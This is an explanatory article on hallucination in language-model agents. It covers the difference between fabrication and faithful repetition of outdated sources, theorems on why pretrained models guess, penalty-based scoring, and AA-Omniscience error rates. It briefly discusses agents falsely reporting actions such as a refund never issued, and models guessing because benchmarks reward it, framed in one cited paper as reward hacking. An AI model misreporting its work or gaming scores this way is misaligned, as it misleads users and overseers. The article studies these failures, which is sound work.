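# Controlling hallucination in language-model agents, and how it differs from governing their sources

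## Fabricated claims, false sources and the terms for each

In research on language models, a hallucination is a plausible claim that a system presents as fact without adequate support. The claim may concern the world, such as a court case that never took place, or the system's own work, such as a refund that it reports issuing but never issued. This definition is narrower than everyday use, in which the word covers almost any wrong answer from a chatbot. The narrower definition is more useful to anyone who has to fix the answers, because a system can also fetch the right page, report it accurately and still be wrong if the page is out of date. Such errors call for source governance, which is the rules and work that decide which sources a system may use and how people vet, rank and record them and keep them current.

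### Models, agents and retrieval

A language model is a program that continues text. It calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, based on everything written so far. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, appends it and repeats the calculation. In a stage called pretraining, developers set the model's internal numbers by having it predict the next word across huge amounts of text. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), statements in that text aren't labeled true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate. Later training turns the result into something that answers questions and follows instructions, but it still composes each answer word by word, using the same procedure for false sentences as for true ones. Common tests add to the problem by rewarding a guess over "I don't know".

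An agent is a language model that works in several steps and can call tools, such as a search engine, a database or a program that pays out refunds. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which the model drafts a plan, turns it into an action (usually a tool call), takes in the result, adds it to a memory and starts again. They also broaden the term "hallucination" to cover faults at any of these steps. Most systems can log the steps, tool calls and tool outputs, and engineers call this log a trace.

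Retrieval is one of the most common steps for controlling hallucination. Software fetches documents or search results and adds them to the model's input, so that the words it generates next depend on them. A model asked about a shop's refund policy would otherwise have to rely on what it learned in training. Retrieval gives it a page to draw on, and a person can later check the answer against that page.

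### What authors count as a hallucination

Researchers first used "hallucination" for machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). The term then spread to summaries containing passages that the source document did not support, even if those passages were true. Once models began answering questions without a document, there was no source to compare their answers with, so the meaning shifted towards factual error.

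Factuality is whether a claim is true. Faithfulness is whether it follows from the evidence the system had, even if that evidence is false. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "hallucination" for failures of both, which it calls "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination", and many later papers follow this taxonomy.

Liu and colleagues give an example of the trouble this causes. A model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering would mark it correct.

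Researchers also disagree about whether a hallucination has to be false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's page, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so a true claim cannot be one. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) uses a broader definition that covers any statement without qualifying language that a competent expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, combine the two approaches. For open questions, they compare the model's claims with established knowledge, but when the task supplies a document, they count as a hallucination any claim the document does not entail, even a true one.

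Some definitions count any unsupported claim as a hallucination. The one at the start of this section does too, because an agent's operator can usually tell from the trace whether a claim had support, but may need a separate investigation to find out whether it is true. The definition also specifies that the agent "presents as fact" the unsupported claim, since "the refund period is probably 14 days, but check" is a different claim from "the refund period is 14 days".

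### Four answers about a refund

Suppose a shop gives refunds for 14 days, and a customer asks its support agent how long she has to request one. We can classify the possible answers by whether the agent's evidence supported the claim and whether the claim is true.

| Page the agent retrieves | Answer | Supported? | True? | Name | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14 days" | 14 days | Yes | Yes | Correct answer | Nothing to repair |
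| "30 days" (outdated) | 30 days | Yes | No | Faithful error | Source governance |
| "14 days" | 30 days | No | No | Hallucination | Checking the answer against the page |
| None | 14 days | No | Yes | Lucky guess | Retrieval, or declining to answer |

The correct answer needs no repair, though it took two kinds of work: somebody kept the page right, and the agent reported it right.

A model can misstate a source it has been given, for example by outputting a different figure from the one in the document. This was the usual kind of error in summaries by the better models of a few years ago. Ravichander and colleagues took 100 statements that their automatic checker had flagged in summaries by the stronger models in their test (the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3) and classified them by hand. In 83% of them the model had garbled something in the document, and in the other 17% it had brought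 in a fact from outside. The proportions may well differ for current models, but the finding shows that a good source doesn't guarantee a good answer. The control for this kind of error is a verifier, a separate program or model that compares each claim in the answer with the evidence.

A verifier does not catch a faithful error, in which the answer accurately repeats a false source. If the answer and the page both read "30 days", the verifier passes the answer, as it should. Retrieval can create this problem by supplying whatever evidence is in the store to a model that previously had none. To fix it, somebody has to correct the page, withdraw it or rank a newer one above it.

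A lucky guess is not a hallucination under the definition of Kalai and colleagues, but an agent that guesses is still unreliable. Because 14 and 30 days are both common refund periods, an agent that hasn't seen a shop's policy will often guess correctly and get full marks on a test that only compares answers with a key. The same agent will probably be wrong at a shop with a 21-day policy. Developers can control guessing through retrieval, which supplies the missing page, or abstention, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". They can encourage abstention by estimating the model's uncertainty or by training. Abstention also prevents some right answers, because it can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

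The rows of the table are examples, and other combinations fall into the same cells. An agent might retrieve nothing and answer 30, which is also a guess, but a wrong one. It might retrieve the outdated "30" and answer 14. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar case in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta. A document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. They classify the answer as hallucinated although it is true. Overruling the outdated page may please the shop manager, but an agent that overrules its documents from memory will also do so when its memory is out of date. An agent that retrieves "30" and answers 60 needs both a correct source and an answer that follows it, because fixing either fault alone leaves a wrong answer.

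The two questions also apply to actions. If the agent reports that it has paid the refund, the evidence is the record of its tool calls, and the control is to compare the report with that record.

Liu and colleagues define hallucination more formally, in a way that explains why published figures are so hard to compare. In their account, anyone who labels an answer a hallucination has assumed three things: a reference world (what counts as true for this task), a view (the part of that world available to the model) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). An answer hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false under those assumptions. A claim that the reference world leaves open is labelled "unknown" and does not count.

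Under this definition, whether the answer from the outdated page is a hallucination depends on the reference world. If the reference world is the shop's document store, with the retrieved page as the final authority, then "30 days" is true and the agent has not hallucinated. If the reference world is the shop's actual policy, the same answer is a hallucination. A vendor who reports 40% fewer hallucinations might therefore have improved the agent's reading or the shop's pages, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone. In these terms, retrieval changes the view but not the reference world.

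The scheme is more lenient than the definition used here in one respect, since it doesn't count a lucky guess as a hallucination when the reference world is reality. It usefully forces people to write down a choice they were already making.

### Falsehoods learned in training

One kind of error, the imitative falsehood, fits the table badly. Lin, Hilton and Evans use the term in *TruthfulQA* (2021) for false statements that are likely given the training text. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis. Many people have written down this common misconception, and the model had learned to repeat it. The paper contrasts such answers with errors that occur because the model has learned too little, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 × 123.

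Their test consisted of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. These results are now out of date. Kalai and colleagues cite later training methods that reduced common misconceptions, and Bang and colleagues report that the test has since leaked into training data and that some of its official answers are wrong. The web will still contain misconceptions, however.

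Bang and colleagues would say that the arthritis claim had support. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the input. If any part of the training data supports a false claim, they treat the error as a problem of factuality, which needs separate benchmarks. They treat outdated facts the same way. For example, a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. This was false by the time of their paper, but they do not count it as a hallucination. By contrast, *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) includes "outdatedness hallucination" in its list of error types.

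Kalai and colleagues observe that if all the training text were true, a false claim could not be grounded in it, so the two definitions would give the same result for false claims. They differ there only because real training text contains errors and half-truths.

The main argument for Bang and colleagues' criterion is that truth can be contested, while the training data is a definite thing one could in principle consult. In practice, that data is often not public. When Ravichander and colleagues tried to trace hallucinations back to training text, only one of the models they traced, OLMo, had public training data. For the Llama and GPT models, they had to search public collections of web text instead. Bang and colleagues build their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. A company that rents a commercial model has no way to apply the test.

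The tracing also showed that such support can be weak. Ravichander and colleagues examined code in which models imported software packages missing from the public index of Python packages. Between 38% and 72% of the invented names, depending on the model, did occur in the training text or its stand-in. Often the name was correct where it appeared, because it belonged to a private file in somebody's project or to a package since abandoned, and it became false only when the model used it elsewhere. In contrast, when models invented meetings between historical figures, the two names seldom appeared in the same document, so the model had little to copy.

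A page somewhere in the training data is not adequate support for an agent's answer to a customer, because nobody chose that page for the purpose and nobody can produce it. By that reasoning, the knuckle answer counts as a hallucination when an agent gives it from memory. But its cause is much closer to that of a faithful error, which affects what will work against it. Measures of the model's uncertainty are likely to miss it, because the model assigns the false answer a high probability. A vetted medical page and a verifier that compares the answer with it are more likely to work. The developer who selects the training text could also exclude the falsehood, which amounts to source governance at an earlier stage by another company.

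### Who has to repair what

Back in the shop, the customer who was promised 30 days returns on day 20 and the shop turns her away. Her complaint reads the same whether the agent copied an outdated page or misreported a current one. (Working out which of the two happened is a task in itself, and it starts from the trace.)

If the page was outdated, the person who maintains the returns policy can fix the problem by correcting the number and tracking down old copies. Making the agent more faithful to its sources will make things slightly worse, because it will repeat the wrong figure more reliably. If the page was current, the policy team has nothing to correct, and the fix has to come from the people who built the agent or the firm that trained the model. In a small business, the same person may maintain the policy and build the agent. In a bank or a hospital, those jobs usually belong to different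 departments with different budgets, and a complaint filed as "the AI hallucinated" goes to the engineers by default.

Progress on one problem can also hide a lack of progress on the other. Liu and colleagues point out that a model might get better at faithful summarising but worse at factual accuracy, because the tests for each use different reference worlds. Bang and colleagues make a similar point about remedies, noting that abstention prevents made-up content but adds no knowledge, while retrieval adds knowledge that a person may still need to inspect.

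Builders of verification tools tend to be open about what their tools don't check. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for agents that draw on several tools at once. It checks whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the answer credits the right source, but *ProvenanceGuard* states that it does not aim to prove a source clinically or scientifically correct. In one example, an answer cites a patient's chart for the statement that the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths. A trial abstract among the agent's documents may well support the statement, but the chart does not. The agent is at fault because it made up the link between claim and source, which researchers call attribution. This error can also make source governance harder, because if the figure in the abstract later turns out to be wrong, the person sent to correct it will open the patient's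 chart.

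## Why language models guess instead of admitting ignorance

An agent that has never seen a shop's refund policy could say that it doesn't know, but language models often give a specific answer instead, even when the question invites them to decline. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

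*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026, based on their 2025 preprint) explains such answers in two steps. Pretraining produces a model that makes plausible errors, even if every sentence it learned from was true. Developers then compare and select models using tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know", which works against their efforts to train models not to guess.

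### Writing true sentences and recognising them

In their argument about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues relate writing to the yes-or-no question "is this response valid?" A model that writes only valid sentences must, in some sense, be able to tell valid sentences from invalid ones. Statisticians have studied such classification problems for decades and know a good deal about what makes them hard. Kalai and colleagues therefore use the errors a model would make on this question to set a minimum for its errors when it writes.

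Imagine a finite collection of plausible texts, some of them valid and the rest containing an error. The training text comes only from the valid ones. To build the yes-or-no test, mix texts from the training distribution half and half with errors picked at random. The model needs no extra training to take this test, because it already assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above a cut-off, count that as the answer "valid", and otherwise as "error". The cut-off is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 then states:

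err ≥ 2 × err(IIV) − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text written by the model contains an error.
- err(IIV) is the share of the is-it-valid test that the model gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors in the collection.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the texts above the cut-off, and compare the total probability the model gives them with the total probability they have in the training distribution. δ is the gap between the two.

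The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. The model may put an error above the cut-off. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates any error above the cut-off with a probability greater than 1/|E|, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's generation error rate as to its test error rate. The model may also put valid texts below the cut-off. If δ is small, the model assigns about as much total probability below the cut-off as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for very little of that probability, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| in total, so the rest must go to errors.

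For example, suppose the collection consists of the 365 possible statements of one person's birthday, and the model hasn't learned which is right, so it spreads its probability evenly. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It wrongly rejects only the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so err(IIV) is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

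Now suppose the model replies "I don't know" every time, and count that reply as a valid text that does not occur in the training data. The model makes no errors, and the theorem still holds. The model assigns all its probability to a reply that has zero probability in the training distribution, so δ is 1 and the minimum falls below zero.

The theorem therefore matters only for models with a small δ, which pretraining tends to produce. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to real text. If δ were not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down together would reduce that penalty, so training should already have made this adjustment in any sufficiently flexible model that has stopped improving. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in the preprint, fit this reasoning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement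 learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers, made it less so.

(Calibration usually means that a model which claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. δ is a much weaker property of the probabilities behind the text, and a model that gave every text in the collection the same probability would have a δ of zero. The theorem is no argument against models that state their confidence accurately.)

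The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so bad sources cannot explain the minimum error rate. Source governance at the training stage can therefore solve only part of the problem, because a developer could vet every sentence and still end up with a model that fabricates. Real training text does contain falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to push error rates higher as models copy misconceptions, which the previous section discussed.

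Errors can also be sorted by what makes the yes-or-no question hard. Spelling follows patterns, so pretrained models rarely misspell. Counting letters follows a simple rule, but some models are poorly suited to it. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 across ten trials, probably in part because it receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K). DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a better model won't help with a birthday that the training text never mentioned.

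### Facts that the training text states once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum hallucination rate from the share of facts that the training text states exactly once, which one could in principle measure. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

Facts that appear only once in the training text indicate how much the text left out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next bird she sees will be a species new to her. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, questions about birthdays it never mentions will be common, and a calibrated model can only guess at those. The model could memorise the birthdays that appear once, so those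 need not be the ones it gets wrong.

Theorem 3 gives the exact statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples. |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a single question (the smallest number, if questions differ), which is 364 for a birthday. The term containing N allows for chance, and it is large unless N is very large. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion. The figure of "at least 20%" applies only in the limit of huge training sets.

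The setting is also idealised. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that answer can be written only one way. The model is asked each question as often as it occurs in the training distribution. The training data may include "I don't know" as a reply, and the model may give that reply without it counting as an error. The preprint argues that relaxing some of these conditions, for example by allowing several ways to write a fact, would raise the error rate further.

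The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that a model's output cannot depend on an answer absent from its training data. Such an answer can be treated as if it were chosen after training, so the model has no better than even odds of telling right from wrong. The supplement also describes a simple learner that comes close to the minimum. It memorises every fact in its training data. For other facts, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random, so all its errors concern those facts.

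The result fits the familiar observation that models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear often in the training text, but do worse on one-off details like those in obituaries or town meeting notes. Kalai and colleagues also say that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the link between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

Invented references fit this explanation less well. The titles of published books and articles appear in many places, such as CVs, web pages and other papers, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for making references up. Kalai and colleagues answer that their theorem gives only a minimum, so a higher rate of hallucination doesn't contradict it, and that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it means the singleton rate doesn't explain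 one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

Capital cities are named many times in training text, but a small shop's refund policy, like the details in an obituary, is rarely repeated. It may appear only on the shop's own website, which the training text may not include. An agent that answers from memory will be guessing how many days the policy allows.

The theorem is less useful for the shop's other problem, the outdated page. It builds on a 2024 result by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier result has no standard of truth beyond the documents themselves. Under that standard, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, so a falsehood copied from Wikipedia doesn't count. The newer theorem separates valid texts from errors but assumes that the training distribution contains no errors. Both results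 therefore cover fabrication but not faithful errors.

### What a test pays for a guess

Kalai and colleagues accept that the training after pretraining reduces hallucination. They blame scoring for much of what remains.

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on influential leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 as an unhelpful reply, while an answer with some hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

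Two of OpenAI's own models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower on the ordinary test because it abstained, even though it could answer at least as many questions correctly.

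The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability q of being right can expect to score this much by guessing:

q − L(1 − q)

Guessing is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives q(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if q is above the threshold

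t = L/(1 + L)

With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. A guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so the model should abstain. With an 80% chance, a guess earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. Ordinary scoring has L = 0, so its threshold is zero. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. The preprint mistakenly pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. A reward for abstaining can create the same incentive. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, the threshold is again 75%.

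Some school and university exams have long penalised wrong answers, and students know the rule in advance. Benchmarks with error penalties have mostly applied them at scoring without stating them in the prompt. A model that is 60% confident in an answer then has no basis for deciding whether to give it, and a developer has to pick one level of caution for every purpose. Yet some errors do far more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They want popular benchmarks to do this, because specialised hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

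### Stating the penalty in the question

To test the proposal, they asked whether a developer who looked only at the score would adopt a simple measure against hallucination. Under this measure, the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it replies "I don't know". The experiment, run in February 2026, used the SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time. A separate model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers.

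The table gives each result without the check and then with it. The first two columns come from ordinary questions that don't mention scoring. For those questions, Kalai and colleagues report scores with and without a penalty, and the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers, to within about a point.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score, rule stated, L = 0 | Score, rule stated, L = 1 |
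|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors. It also lowered accuracy for all four models, so each would have scored lower on an ordinary leaderboard despite making fewer errors. When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

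At L = 0, the model was told to always guess, so the check had it choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The gains of one or two hundredths of a point in that condition show that a second attempt helps a little, but they are not evidence about abstaining. For L = 1, the check also raised scores on the ordinary questions when the graders applied the penalty without announcing it. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.28. Most of the incentive to adopt the check therefore comes from the penalty itself rather than from announcing it.

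Stating the rule lets models adapt to it. Without the check, announcing a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. As the stated threshold rose, the models abstained more in all cases but one. But they still abstained far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

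The models' ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Claude Opus 4.5 was last on plain accuracy but narrowly second when the graders applied an unannounced penalty of 1. When the penalty was announced, it was last again because the others became more cautious. Kalai and colleagues warn against reading much into these comparisons, since they used default settings without tuning or adjusting for cost. They chose the check for its simplicity and mention that other methods may work better or cost less. They also concede that ordinary questions are closer to real use, since users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A customer who asks about refunds won't add that errors lose 3 points, so the shop would have to put the threshold into the agent's instructions.

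The experiment shows that a developer who cared only about accuracy would turn down a useful safeguard, but not that leaderboards cause hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that developers in effect optimise for such scores when they choose data, designs and training methods, but they don't measure this. Their own data include a partial counterexample. Leaderboards may put real pressure on companies, but OpenAI was evidently able to resist it when it released GPT-5-mini, which declined nearly two thirds of the SimpleQA questions and so scored below an older model.

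### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued that hallucination is inevitable. They define it as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct output. They conclude that a model used as a general problem solver will always hallucinate on some inputs, because no model can learn every computable function.

Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, though the theorems above might seem to support it. Their minimum applies to calibrated pretrained models, and finished products go through further training that can move them away from calibration in the sense of δ. As a counterexample, the preprint describes a program that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. In a talk about the work, Santosh Vempala,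 speaking for Kalai and colleagues, said that training after pretraining could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of hallucination. If it means any mismatch with the correct output, then "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the question has an answer, and the database program hallucinates constantly. If it means only unsupported claims presented as fact, the program never hallucinates. The second definition is more useful to the operator of a support agent, because a customer who hears "I don't know" can ask a member of staff, while one who hears an unsupported "30 days" may act on it.

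The counterexample has limited bearing on language models, because the database program can look up whether it has an answer and a language model has no such list. To abstain on the right questions, the model has to tell valid answers from invalid ones, which is much the same problem that caused its errors. Where it can't, it can avoid errors only by also withholding right answers. In the experiment, abstaining cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors by about 19 points but lowered its accuracy by 10 points. It was still wrong on 9% of the questions, where both its attempts agreed on a false answer or the judging step missed a difference between them.

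The preprint also cites more abstract work by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which shows a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model can avoid hallucination by producing a narrower range of outputs, and how much it must leave out depends on how well it can recognise the limits of its knowledge.

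*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two positions, arguing that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination and that scoring practices then amplify it. This view is closer to that of Kalai and colleagues than the word "inevitable" suggests. OpenAI's page on their paper agrees that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions cannot be answered. It differs in holding that a model can decline those questions, so hallucinating on them is not inevitable.

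Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to hallucination: the model lacks the fact, and scoring rewards it for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that their analysis doesn't separate the two empirically, though it describes itself as a complement to their work, not a correction. It proposes separating them by comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to retrieve the fact in both, but the honest answer differs, so a difference in its behaviour is hard to attribute to missing knowledge.

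The right control depends on why the model invents citations. If it does so mainly because it cannot recall the real ones, a search tool should prevent most of them. If it does so mainly because training rewarded it for always producing an answer, it may still invent one when the search finds nothing. The preprint argues that this applies to retrieval in general, because under right-or-wrong scoring a model whose search has failed still does better to guess.

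## Measuring how often a system makes things up

A shop that gives its support agent a search tool, or tells it to decline when unsure, will want to know whether the agent now makes fewer things up. The shop can ask it a set of questions, grade the answers and count the errors, but the choices made at each step can greatly change the result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives hallucination rates of 5.3% and 82% for two closely related versions of DeepSeek V3.2. Both figures can be right, because they come from different tests with different denominators.

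### Questions and grades in AA-Omniscience

The 82% comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications. It then reworded or deleted any that were ambiguous or that asked about a source instead of its subject, such as when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard enough, so a model's error rate on it is likely to be much higher than on everyday questions. The researchers concede that the wording may favour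 GPT-5 and related models.

The model under test answers from memory, with no documents or tools. Its instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model compares each answer with an answer key and assigns one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "24.8" is graded correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the grade is "not attempted".

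Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

- c is the number of correct answers.
- p is the number of partially correct answers.
- i is the number of incorrect answers.
- a is the number of questions the model declined.

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so a model with equal numbers of each scores 0, and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A program that declined every question would also score 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that it would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested, because only three scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8.

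The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, out of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

### One set of answers, several error rates

Suppose two models each get the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 600 right and 350 wrong and declines 50. Model B gets 450 right and 110 wrong and declines 440. Neither gives partial answers.

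| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 600/1,000 = 60% | 450/1,000 = 45% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 350/1,000 = 35% | 110/1,000 = 11% |
| Wrong ÷ attempted questions | 350/950 = 37% | 110/560 = 20% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate (wrong ÷ all responses that were not correct) | 350/400 = 87.5% | 110/550 = 20% |
| AA-Omniscience index | 25 | 34 |

Model A is ahead by 15 points on accuracy and behind on everything else. Somebody who wanted to criticise it could truthfully give its error rate as 87.5%, and its developer could truthfully give it as 35%. (Model B's two figures of 20% match only because it happens to have declined about as many questions as it got right.)

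For a customer, the most relevant figure is probably the share of attempted answers that are wrong, since it estimates the chance that the answer she is reading is false. The AA-Omniscience rate is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to give the model a search tool, because it describes what the model does when it doesn't know the answer. Model A will usually make something up, while model B will usually decline, which lets the software run a search.

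Which model leads the index depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer loses L points, model A scores 600 − 350L and model B scores 450 − 110L, so they tie when L is 0.625. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point instead of one. Model A would then lead on the index by 42.5 to 39.5. With a penalty of 3, it would trail by −45 to 12. Whoever chooses between the models has to set L, and it should be high for refund promises that the shop must honour.

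The hallucination rate can also mislead when read alone. A model with 900 right answers, 90 wrong ones and 10 abstentions has a rate of 90%, worse than model A's, although it is wrong on only 9% of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for early September 2026 showed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It cannot answer many of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all the rest, which is good behaviour but doesn't make it a useful source of facts.

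Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a popular overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the overall score and 1 minus the hallucination rate another 5%. Under these weights model B would earn 8.5 of the 15 available points and model A about 6.6. Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream leaderboards to penalise wrong answers, and this one now does, though the instructions to the model don't state the size of the penalty.

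### The scores in late 2026

On 5 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the original 6,000-question test with an index of 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 43. Less than a year earlier, the best score had been 4.8. Artificial Analysis changed the grading model in between, but that change can hardly explain a gain of 39 points.

In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy to separate the models, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions. By 1 November, the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. Most models scored lower on the new set. Claude Fable 5.1 scored three points higher, but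 because the questions changed, this is no evidence that it had improved.

The leaders show the same reversal as models A and B. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its index of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its index implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, or its index would have put it in the top three.

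### Tests with and without a document

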